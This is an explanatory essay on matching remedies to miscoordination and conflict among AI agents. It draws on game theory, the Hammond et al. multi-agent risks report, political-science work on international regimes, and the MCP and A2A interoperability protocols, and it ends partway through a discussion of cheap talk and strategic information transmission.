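# Matching Remedies to Miscoordination and Conflict Among AI Agents

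## What are miscoordination and conflict, and which remedies are prescribed for each?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, its principal, with some freedom to choose how. When agents meet in the course of their work, things can go wrong in two ways that look much the same to a bystander. An example of the first is two delivery robots with the same owner that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Both swerve to the same side, stop, and try the other side, and neither gets past. The owner wants both to get through and does not care which side each one takes. An example of the second is two robots with rival owners that approach a loading bay with room for one. Each speeds up to be first, they jam the entrance, and both owners lose time that a queue would have saved.

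The corridor is a case of miscoordination, in which agents with the same or nearly the same preferences over outcomes fail to align their actions. The loading bay is a case of conflict, in which agents with partly different preferences reach one outcome when another available outcome would have been better for all of them. In this literature, the term "conflict" does not imply violence or hostility. The remedies commonly prescribed for miscoordination are communication, conventions (shared rules that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do) and technical standards. Those commonly prescribed for conflict are incentives, outside enforcement, commitment devices (by which an agent binds its own future action) and surrogate goals (added goals meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about).

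The robot example illustrates the reasoning behind this. A rule that every robot keeps right keeps the corridor clear, because a robot can only lose by deviating when the other robot keeps right. But if the rule is that robots take turns at the loading bay, each owner still has the same reason to jump the queue. Game theory defines this difference precisely.

### Four games

Game theorists use a payoff table to describe an encounter between two agents. Each agent picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and each combination of actions gives each agent a payoff, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The table below shows the payoffs for four standard games, with the first agent's payoff listed first in each pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A means cooperating and B means defecting.

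| Game | Both play A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both play B | Equilibria | Outcomes on the Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both A; both B | Both A; both B |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both A; both B | Both A |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | Both A; both B | Both A; both B |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both B | All except both B |

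An action is dominant if it is an agent's best choice whatever the other agent does. A combination of actions is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing only its own action. The table leaves out equilibria in which agents choose at random. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no available outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

The corridor is a case of pure coordination. Neither action is dominant, because each robot's best choice depends on what the other does. There are two equilibria, equally good for both robots, and the only difficulty is choosing the same one. If each robot chooses by a coin toss, they collide half the time. Anything that lets both robots know which equilibrium to aim for solves the problem, and it need not change the payoffs.

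The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both agents like the outcome "both A" best, but A is risky because an agent that plays A while its partner plays B gets 0, whereas B always yields at least 1. If an agent believes its partner will play A with probability p, it expects 5p from playing A and 3p + (1 − p) from playing B, so A is the better choice only if p is above one third. If both agents think p is lower than that, they will both play B and get 1 each instead of 5, even though neither would gain from the other's loss at the outcome they both like best.

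In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents would rather spend the evening together at either of two venues than apart, but each prefers a different venue. In one equilibrium, the agents randomise, each picking its own favourite with probability 3/5. They then choose the same venue only 12 times in 25, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2. Neither agent can improve on that by changing its choice alone, but both would gain by agreeing on either venue, since even the less preferred one gives an agent 2.

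The loading bay fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, with queuing as cooperation and rushing as defection. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against an agent that cooperates and 1 instead of 0 against an agent that defects, so defection is dominant. Both agents defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Knowing what the other agent will do doesn't help, because defection is the best reply either way. Changing the payoffs would help, since a fine of more than 1 that is certain to follow each defection makes cooperation dominant.

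As the frontier column shows, the Prisoner's Dilemma outcome in which one agent defects and the other cooperates lies on the Pareto frontier, because no other outcome raises the cooperator's payoff of 0 without lowering the defector's payoff of 3. That outcome may be unfair, but only mutual defection is wasteful in the Pareto sense.

### How the AI literature defines the two failures

The definitions above follow Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hammond (2023) had already sketched the sorting procedure in a talk with the same title. The first step is to ask whether cooperation among the agents is desirable. If it is, the next step is to ask what kind of game they are playing. In a common-interest game, where all the agents share the same goals, the failure to look for is miscoordination. In a mixed-motive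 game, where their interests partly agree and partly clash, it is conflict. In a constant-sum game, one agent's gain is always another's loss, so the group has no joint gain to miss.

Under Hammond and colleagues' 2025 definition, miscoordination arises when agents with a mutual and clear objective cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. To share an objective, agents must rank the outcomes identically, as two teammates do when their team wins a prize together or not at all. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric preferences but not a shared objective. People rarely meet this standard, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. Software agents can meet it more easily because a designer can give several of them the same goal. In practice, the most likely case is a single principal deploying several agents on one task. Agents of different principals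 can also come close enough. Two self-driving cars on the same road, for example, would lose far more in a collision than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment to show that shared goals do not guarantee success. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model already dated by 2025, and trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, compared with 31 of 40 for the trained pair. Each rule was workable by itself, and the failures came from combining them. Because the experimenters built in the incompatibility, the experiment is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate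 of how often agents in real use would have clashing rules.

The same report describes two other causes of miscoordination besides incompatible strategies. Agents that learn together may be unable to tell whose action caused a good or bad result (the credit assignment problem). Agents may also meet too briefly, or have to act too fast, to learn each other's habits or exchange messages.

The definition of conflict is broader than everyday usage and covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. Examples include war, lawsuits, the exhaustion of a shared fishery, and a race between legislatures to set the weakest rules. Hammond and colleagues give the mundane example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This benefits the user, but if every assistant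 does it, nobody can book a table. They classify this as a social dilemma, and list military escalation and coercion as the other main instances of conflict.

Two of the four games are clear cases under the definitions. A mismatch in pure coordination is miscoordination, and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is conflict. The Stag Hunt is less clear. Its agents agree on the best outcome but rank the others differently, because each would rather be the one who gets 3 than the one who gets 0, so the game fails a strict requirement of identical preferences. But Hammond and colleagues also say that miscoordination can occur when agents have substantial common interest without identical objectives, which describes the Stag Hunt well.

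The third failure the report describes is collusion, in which agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high. Remedies for collusion aim to break up that cooperation, so the prescription examined here does not cover it.

### Does greater capability help?

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Better robots in the corridor would exchange a message and pass. Conflict may get worse, because more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively, and those objectives remain in tension with the outcome everyone would prefer. The robots at the loading bay, for example, would get in front of each other faster if they were more capable.

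The report infers this forecast from the structure of incentives, without measurements, and qualifies both halves. Miscoordination could persist among very capable agents where decisions take a split second, communication uses a lot of resources, or privacy limits what agents may share. Agents also have to notice that they need to coordinate, which is not always obvious in unfamiliar situations, and those with different interfaces to their tools may interpret the same words as different actions. Capable AI systems could also reduce conflict by searching a wider range of possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. The report therefore explains how conflict could get worse but does not claim that it will on balance.

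If the forecast is right, it affects where to direct effort, because a remedy for miscoordination may be needed only until agents improve, whereas a remedy for conflict has to keep working as agents get better at evading it.

### The remedies on each side

The overview table in the report sets out research directions for each failure. The explanations in the right-hand column below condense the report's discussion.

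| Failure | Direction | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Communication | Agents share information and intentions over a channel whose messages all of them tie to the same actions |
| Miscoordination | Norms and conventions | Designers write common rules, or the agents develop them over time |
| Miscoordination | Modelling other agents | Agents predict each other's behaviour, which matters most when they can exchange few messages or none |
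| Conflict | Learning peer and pool incentivisation | Agents or a system designer learn to reward and penalise others so that cooperation pays |
| Conflict | Establishing trust | Agents make credible commitments or become transparent to one another |
| Conflict | Normative approaches to equilibrium selection | General principles, such as theories of fair bargaining, pick one of several possible agreements |
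| Conflict | Cooperative dispositions | Developers train agents to value the future more or to dislike unequal results |
| Conflict | Agent governance | Laws, institutions and human oversight constrain what agents do |
| Conflict | Evidential reasoning | An agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a very similar agent will choose |

The prescription only partly matches this list. Both include communication and conventions. Incentives correspond to peer and pool incentivisation, commitment devices to establishing trust, and outside enforcement to agent governance. The prescription also includes two remedies that have no separate row.

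One addition is the published technical standard, particularly the interoperability protocol, which lets agents built by different parties find and message each other or use the same tools. Hammond and colleagues come close to this when they say, in discussing communication, that safety-critical settings may need protocols for messages between agents, whether people introduce them or the agents invent them. Placing standards under miscoordination is a natural extension because a standard resembles a written convention, but it assumes that the parties care far more about having one standard than about which one they get.

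The other addition is the surrogate goal. Hammond and colleagues mention, when discussing cooperative dispositions, that instructing agents to act on objectives other than their true ones can sometimes guarantee an improvement for everyone. A surrogate goal applies that idea to threats. The principal has its agent treat some harmless loss as if it mattered a great deal. An extorter may then threaten to cause that loss, and if it carries out the threat, the principal loses little.

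The prescription as people usually state it omits four rows of the table: normative approaches to equilibrium selection, modelling other agents, cooperative dispositions and evidential reasoning. The last three work inside an agent, through its predictions, its training or its way of deciding, so they are unavailable when somebody else builds the other agent. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that a conflict remedy that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that rewrites the agents' objectives, is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested companies develop the agents. A single owner can sometimes eliminate a conflict by giving both of its agents the same goal.

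The table lists directions, the term used in its title column, rather than proven cures. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described many results on commitment and transparency as still theoretical. Methods by which agents learn to influence one another's incentives had worked only for fairly simple learning agents and had not really transferred to agents built on language models.

The two halves of the table overlap more than the prescription suggests. Norms appear under miscoordination as rules for which of several equilibria to play, such as keeping right on the road. In the text on conflict, they are rules that encourage or punish behaviour, often by transferring payoffs from one agent to another, as a fine for queue-jumping does. Equilibrium selection is listed under conflict, although it resembles coordination in helping agents settle on one solution among many. It is listed there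 because several parties can each make a reasonable demand on a shared resource, and it may be impossible to meet them all.

### The older distinction among states

Political scientists matched remedies to failures in this way decades before AI agents became a concern. They wanted to explain why sovereign states, with no government above them, would bind themselves to international regimes, meaning arrangements that replace independent decisions with joint ones. Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that self-interested states do so in two kinds of situation, and that each kind produces a different sort of regime. Stein's book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) reprints the article almost unchanged.

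In what Stein called a dilemma of common interests, states that decide independently reach an equilibrium they all like less than some other outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. The better outcome is not an equilibrium, so each state would gain immediately by cheating on it, and the states need what Stein called collaboration. Their agreement must define cheating, and each party must be confident of detecting it. *Why Nations Cooperate* gives the example of the SALT arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and attributes the elaborate verification in such agreements to the constant temptation to break them. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among producers, needed extensive enforcement for the same reason.

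A dilemma of common aversions has several equilibria, and the states mainly want to avoid ending up at none of them. Coordination is enough here, and conventions can provide it. Stein called such arrangements self-enforcing, in a narrow sense. A driver who takes the wrong side of the road is immediately harmed by his own act, without anyone having to retaliate. This distinguishes a convention from a promise kept only because the other side would later punish a breach.

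Stein's labels are easy to confuse with the AI terminology. Hammond and colleagues call a setting common-interest when the agents have identical preferences, but Stein's "dilemma of common interests" is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they would class as conflict.

Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that political scientists had come to treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as though it were the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with a coordination game, varying the number of strategies, repetitions and players, and the distribution of power among the players. The two games had different implications for how institutionalised, stable and adaptable a regime would be, and for the role a dominant state would play in it. He meant the coordination model to supplement the Prisoner's Dilemma, not replace it. Snidal's article is not quite independent support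 for Stein's 1982 paper, since by Stein's own account it restated and expanded many of that paper's points.

Both arguments are mainly deductions from payoff tables, illustrated with cases from diplomacy. They are convincing about what follows if a given table is the right one. Haggard and Simmons (1987) identify the weakness in *Theories of International Regimes*: "Deciding what the game is may be as difficult as solving it." An analyst who sees cooperation collapse is tempted to write down a Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards, but a table made to fit the outcome has no predictive value. Analysts of AI agents face the same temptation because they can see the agents' failures in a log but often can't see the preferences of the agents' principals.

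Stein classified the Battle of the Sexes differently from the AI taxonomy, as a dilemma of common aversions and therefore a case for coordination. His example was two cars that reach a crossroads at the same moment. Neither driver wants a crash or a standoff, and neither wants to be the one who waits. A rule could let Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which would always favour the same drivers, or it could give priority to whichever car comes from the right, so that each driver sometimes goes first and sometimes waits. Stein granted that a rule is harder to agree on the more the parties' interests diverge, but thought that once it existed it would need no policing. A party that broke it would do so openly, accepting a loss to force a switch to the other equilibrium. With the payoffs above, an agent stuck with 2 that holds out for one round gives up 2, and if its partner then yields, it recovers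 the loss after two rounds at 3.

Hammond and colleagues classify situations by preferences instead of by equilibria. The two drivers rank the outcomes differently and a standoff is off the Pareto frontier, so on a strict reading the same crossroads is a case of conflict. The choice of label matters more if such games are common, and James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, objected that nearly every attempt at cooperation includes a dispute of this kind over terms. A designer who follows Stein would only write a right-of-way rule for the crossroads, while one who follows Hammond and colleagues' 2025 definitions would also ask whether both drivers have reason to accept that particular rule.

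## Why do conventions and technical standards cure miscoordination?

Stein and the AI taxonomy classify the crossroads differently, but the corridor is an easy case for both because nobody needs to police the rule once the robots have one. The payoffs of the pure coordination game explain why. Suppose a warehouse's robots meet in random pairs and a share q of them keep right. A robot earns a payoff of 1 if it passes its partner and 0 if it is blocked. Keeping right has an expected payoff of q and keeping left has an expected payoff of 1 − q, so keeping right is better whenever q is above one half. If nine robots in ten keep right, a robot that switches to the left lowers its expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.1. It loses out because it is blocked more often, whether or not anyone notices the breach.

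If nine robots in ten kept left, the same calculation would lead the rest to keep left too. When the robots split evenly, neither side is better and there is no convention to follow. A convention enforces itself only once agents expect one another to follow it, so something must first create that expectation.

### Where the expectation comes from

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used the example of a dropped telephone call. If both people redial, each finds the line busy, and if both wait, nobody calls. It hardly matters who redials, as long as only one does. For Lewis, a pattern of behaviour is a convention when the members of a group follow it, expect the others to follow it, and prefer to follow it if the others do. There must also be another pattern that could have worked as well, such as the receiver redialling instead of the caller. All of this must be common knowledge,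 meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Lewis also used a stricter test than equilibrium. In what he called a coordination equilibrium, no agent would be better off if any single agent, itself or another, had acted differently. Two robots that both keep right pass this test, because each also does better when the other keeps right. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium but fails the test, since each agent would get 3 instead of 1 if its partner cooperated. When a convention passes this test, no agent has a reason to hide the rule from a newcomer or misstate it, so publishing the rule can be enough.

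The economist Thomas Schelling had asked how people coordinate when they have no rule and cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described informal experiments in which people had to match the choice of an unseen partner. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match about three times in four, versus half the time if they tossed coins. Asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York City, most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning options that stand out and that each person expects to stand out to the other. Lewis treated precedent as one source of this prominence, because the solution that worked last time stands out.

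Focal points depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, whose trains into New York arrive at Grand Central. Two AI agents built on the same language model share much of their background, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that such agents may reason about each other more easily. Agents from different developers may have less in common. They can still coordinate if one announces what it will do and the others follow, or if all observe the same outside signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Both methods need a channel or signal that every agent already reads the same way.

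### Competent alone, incompatible together

A designer can build a strong chess program without knowing whom it will play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Hammond and colleagues point out that games of common interest offer no such guarantee. These games often have a vast number of good but incompatible solutions, so an agent can play one perfectly and still fail because its partner is playing another. The problem gets worse when each agent sees only part of the situation.

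Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner one has never met or trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game of ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without talking, and they earn money only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time, but a pair trained elsewhere will probably settle on a different one. If agents from different pairs then play together, and each agent's lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average.

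The tenth lever would have earned them 0.9, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out. Hu and colleagues' method steers agents towards such choices. During training it randomly relabels the interchangeable levers, so a habit of picking, say, the fourth lever stops working. In effect, agents learn to look for Schelling's focal points. The method works only if the partner's designer also trained it to play with strangers, since a partner with a fixed habit will keep pulling its usual lever.

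Hammond and colleagues put language models in the same position in a driving experiment with conflicting American and Indian rules. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of GPT-3.5 on each country's rules, using questions and answers about emergency lanes, yielding and related manoeuvres that GPT-4 had written and people had reviewed. In every simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Each model used GPT-4 Vision's description of the scene to choose a simple action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if the two cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 failures for the copies without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models often failed because they disagreed about which side to yield to.

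A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, and it shows that training each agent to suit its own setting can make a pair of them perform worse together. The untrained copies plausibly failed less often because their common origin gave them similar habits, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include two copies trained on the same country's rule, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the clash between rules and how much from fine-tuning itself. Hammond and colleagues call the test simple and say that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

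The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 Vision from 2023, and some of the report's case studies came from a 2023 hackathon. A newer model might work out the local rule from road signs or from which side other cars drive on. Without such clues, even an agent that reasons better could not work out which rule its partner follows, because neither rule is better than the other.

Agents can also develop conventions by themselves. Hammond and colleagues cite Köster and colleagues (2020), in which learning agents established conventions and switched between them, sometimes giving up part of their own objective to do so. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), who found that even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can help a group adapt. Such rules help because agents learn something from seeing whether others follow them. But a convention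 that emerges in one population may not fit one that emerged in another, so agents that will meet strangers have reason to follow a published rule.

### What an interoperability protocol fixes

The two most prominent technical standards for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. Before that, developers had to write custom code for each pairing of a model with a tool, as Sarkar and Sarkar explain in *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025). Connecting 20 models to 50 tools would take up to 1,000 custom connections, but only 70 implementations if they all used one protocol.

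An exchange under MCP involves a client, which is part of the AI application, and a server, which offers tools such as a database search. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification sets out the steps:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs that the tool accepts.
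3. The language model picks a tool, and the client sends a request with the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The server returns a result or an error. If a date was in the wrong format, for example, the error explains the problem so that the model can correct it and try again.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol dropped the opening handshake between client and server. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities, and a client can make a separate call to learn a server's capabilities in advance. An optional extension lets the client keep checking the progress of long tasks.

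A2A deals with a harder case, where the other party is an agent whose tools, memory, model and plans are hidden. Suppose a planning agent needs another company's agent to find a driving route that avoids tolls. As Ghumare describes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the planner first fetches the other agent's card, a file with a standard name and location on that company's web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, with descriptions and sample requests, and the planner uses these to decide whether to send the job. The card also lists the connections the agent accepts, in order of preference, and the planner takes the first one it can use.

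The planner then sends a message whose parts each hold text, raw data, a link or structured data. The other agent may answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and one of nine states. Two states mean that work is under way (submitted and working), two that the agent is waiting (for more input or for authorisation), and four that the task has ended (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected). The ninth is a technical placeholder. Without common states, the planner might wait for a route while the other agent waits for a starting address, leaving both stuck like the robots in the corridor.

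Many of these choices are as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on. In July 2025 A2A's developers changed the name of the card file from "agent.json" to "agent-card.json". Either name works, but a client that looks only for the old one will not find a card that exists only under the new one. Versions can also mismatch. A client that sends no version number is treated as using version 0.3, and if it contacts an agent that accepts only version 1.0, it gets an error identifying the problem. The agent can fix this by offering both versions on its card. The standard turns some mismatches from silent failures into errors that a developer can find and fix, though it does not prevent every mismatch.

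### Who maintains the protocols, and who uses them

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In August IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP, according to AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among AAIF's key backers. By AAIF's own count, its membership had grown from fewer than 40 organisations at its December 2025 launch to more than 250.

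The corridor calculation would predict IBM's decision, since a standard becomes more useful to each party as more parties adopt it. Common ownership also gives competitors some assurance that no single company will change the rules to suit itself.

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations back A2A, which it says is in production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside apps. These figures come from the bodies that promote the protocols, and they measure interest better than results. Automated systems can download the same software many times, and an organisation can back a standard without using it much. None of the figures shows whether agents that use a protocol fail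 to coordinate less often than agents that don't.

Official bodies have played a smaller part in writing these rules than companies, which produced MCP and A2A. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now runs to 2026, lists the initiative among recent institutional developments.

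Earlier standards for software agents had less success. In their survey, Petrova and colleagues describe two attempts. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents produced a family of standards that never spread across the open web. The Semantic Web of the 2000s was a plan to label web pages so that machines could read their meaning, but it stalled because agreeing on common vocabularies was difficult and labelling took a lot of work. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was that agents were not capable enough to make adoption worthwhile. This history fits the theory that agents have a reason to keep to a convention others follow, but that this reason does little to get an unused standard started.

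### Limits that remain when interests agree

Agents can coordinate on something only if they know it needs coordinating. Suppose one of a company's agents schedules repairs to a computer system and another schedules backups. If both choose Sunday at 2 a.m., the backup fails. They share a goal and could exchange messages through A2A, but neither has a reason to send one until it knows about the other's plan, and A2A does not reveal an agent's internal plans. If somebody foresaw the problem, a convention can help, for instance by requiring every agent to enter its bookings in one calendar.

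Agents also have to find each other. A2A's fixed location for the card helps a client that already knows which domain to check, but there is no single settled method for finding an unfamiliar agent with the right skill. A post listed on the Agentic AI Foundation site names five projects and technologies, including A2A, that are exploring the problem.

The same word may also refer to different actions. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", one for searching a customer database and the other for searching the web. The specification recommends prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier to tell them apart, and warns against using the server's own name as the identifier because two servers may share one. The prefix prevents the client from calling the wrong server, but the model still has to work out what each tool does from a written description.

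Petrova and colleagues see this reliance on language models as the main difference from the Semantic Web. Developers no longer have to agree on a vocabulary in advance, because language models can interpret ordinary descriptions, but two models may interpret the same description differently.

A convention enforces itself because no agent gains by abandoning it alone, and for the same reason it can persist after a better one becomes available. Suppose agents use an old standard worth 1 to each partner when both use it, and a new one would be worth 2. If a share r of agents has switched completely, an agent expects 2r from the new standard and 1 − r from the old one, so switching is better only when r is above one third. Below that point, each agent does better by keeping the old standard, although all of them would gain by switching together.

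The standard example of such lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists kept using it although a better layout existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival layout's superiority was weak. Their reply casts doubt on the example more than on the logic of lock-in, which requires only that anyone who switches alone be worse off. An authority can sometimes end lock-in by setting a date for everyone to switch, as Sweden did when it moved all traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one September morning in 1967.

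Switching standards is easier in software because an agent can support two at once, whereas a car cannot drive on both sides of the road. An agent that adds the new standard and keeps the old one earns 2 with other adopters and 1 with everyone else, or 1 + r on average, where r is the share of agents that have adopted the new standard. An agent with only the old standard earns 1. An agent therefore gains by adding the new standard as soon as r exceeds the cost of running both, and if that cost is small, a few early adopters are enough to start the change. A2A agents that list both versions on their cards work this way. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it, which gives developers time to switch. That promise covers changes within one standard. If a better rival came from a different group, no common maintainer would set the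 timetable, and developers would have to run both standards for as long as enough of their partners used only the old one.

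## How much does talking help when interests agree, overlap or clash?

A convention lets agents coordinate without communicating, but agents that can send each other messages may not need one. Two robots in a corridor can avoid a jam if one announces "I'll keep right", even in a warehouse with no traffic rule. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. But a robot that plans to keep left could send the same message, so the other robot needs a reason to believe the message.

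The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, look to the speaker's own interests for a reason to believe what the speaker says. Talk doesn't change the payoffs, but it can change what the listener does, and misleading the listener often hurts the speaker too. For example, a robot that says it will go right and then goes left runs into its partner.

When interests match, talking can even work better than relying on a convention. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two colleagues want to eat together in a small town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they can't talk, they may both go to the station because it stands out, much as Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central, and each gets a payoff of 1. If they talk first, they can agree on a good restaurant, where each gets 3. They can fit their message to the occasion instead of relying on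 a focal point that people settled on before they knew what the occasion required.

Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore all messages. Speakers may then as well send random ones, which listeners are right to ignore. Farrell and Rabin think this is an absurd prediction for people who share a language. Such people start from what the words normally mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents built on language models also share a language, so for them too the main question is usually whether to believe a message rather than what it means.

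### Two tests for a statement of intent

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if a speaker that expects to be believed wants to do what it said. They call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message with both properties is highly credible.

The message "I'll keep right" has both properties. If the other robot believes it and keeps right, the speaker does best by keeping right too. A speaker that plans to keep left does better if the other robot expects that, so it gains nothing by lying.

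In the Prisoner's Dilemma, saying "I'll cooperate" neither gives the speaker a reason to cooperate nor shows that it plans to. If its partner believes the message and cooperates, the speaker gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by keeping its word. A speaker that plans to defect also wants its partner to cooperate, since it then gets 3 instead of 1, so honest and dishonest speakers send the same message. Even a listener that believed the promise would defect.

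In the Stag Hunt, "I'll play A" passes only one of the tests. It is self-committing, because a speaker whose partner plays A gets 5 from A and 3 from B. But a speaker that has decided on B also wants its partner to play A, since it then gets 3 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) concluded that the listener learns nothing from the message, because speakers will send it whether they plan to play A or B.

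The reply to Aumann is that a speaker that expects to be believed has no reason to play B, so the lie appeals only to a speaker that already doubts its message will work. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. How reassuring the message has to be depends on the payoffs. With the numbers used so far, an agent should play A if it thinks the probability that its partner will play A is above one third. In the version Farrell and Rabin discuss, two hunters who both hunt stag get 9 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chases rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both chase rabbits. With these payoffs, a hunter should hunt stag only if it thinks the probability that its partner will do so is above seven eighths.

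### When both agents have something to say

A message in the Battle of the Sexes passes both tests. An agent that says it is going to its favourite venue will want to go there if its partner believes it, and an agent on its way to the other venue would gain nothing by lying. If only one agent can speak, it names its favourite and the other follows. If both speak, each may name its own favourite, which leaves them as uncoordinated as the robots that keep swerving to the same side.

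*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models this as rounds of simultaneous announcements. The agents act on the first pair of announcements that name the same venue. If no pair matches before the rounds run out, they choose at random, as they would without talking, and each gets 1.2 on average under the payoffs in the first section's table.

Suppose there is one round of talk, and each agent insists on its favourite venue with probability x. Insisting yields 3 if the other gives way and 1.2 if the other insists too, for an average of 3(1 − x) + 1.2x. Giving way yields 2 if the other insists and 1.2 if both give way, for an average of 2x + 1.2(1 − x). The agents are willing to randomise only if the two averages are equal, which makes x about 0.69. Each then expects 1.75, and they end up at the same venue about 70% of the time, compared with 48% without talking.

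A second round raises the expected payoff to 1.96. Further rounds bring it closer to 2 but never past it, because each agent insists more when more chances to talk remain. With unlimited talk, the agents would still miss each other one time in five, and each would do no better on average than if it had conceded at the start. Agents that always met and took turns getting the better payoff would average 2.5. Farrell shows more generally that cheap talk cannot achieve complete coordination in this type of game if there is even a small conflict of interest.

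Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk when it is unclear who has the final word. For example, the priority rule at Stein's crossroads saves the drivers from arguing about who goes first.

### Talking about facts

The messages discussed so far are about what an agent will do. Agents also report things that only they know, and a partial clash of interests makes these reports vaguer but not worthless. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much vaguer in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

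Suppose a department's agent knows what share t of a company's delivery vans the department needs tomorrow, where t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A scheduling agent hears the department's request and allocates a share a. The scheduler wants to match the need, so its loss is (a − t)². The department wants a little more than it needs, so its loss is (a − t − b)², where b is its bias. Both know b.

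With a bias of 0.1, exact requests cannot be truthful. If the scheduler took them at face value, the department would ask for 0.1 too much. If the scheduler subtracted 0.1 from every request, the department would add 0.2. But suppose the department can say only "small", meaning a need below 0.3, or "large", meaning a need above it. The scheduler's best response is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". A department that needs 0.2 would like 0.3. It can exaggerate only by saying "large", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it tells the truth.

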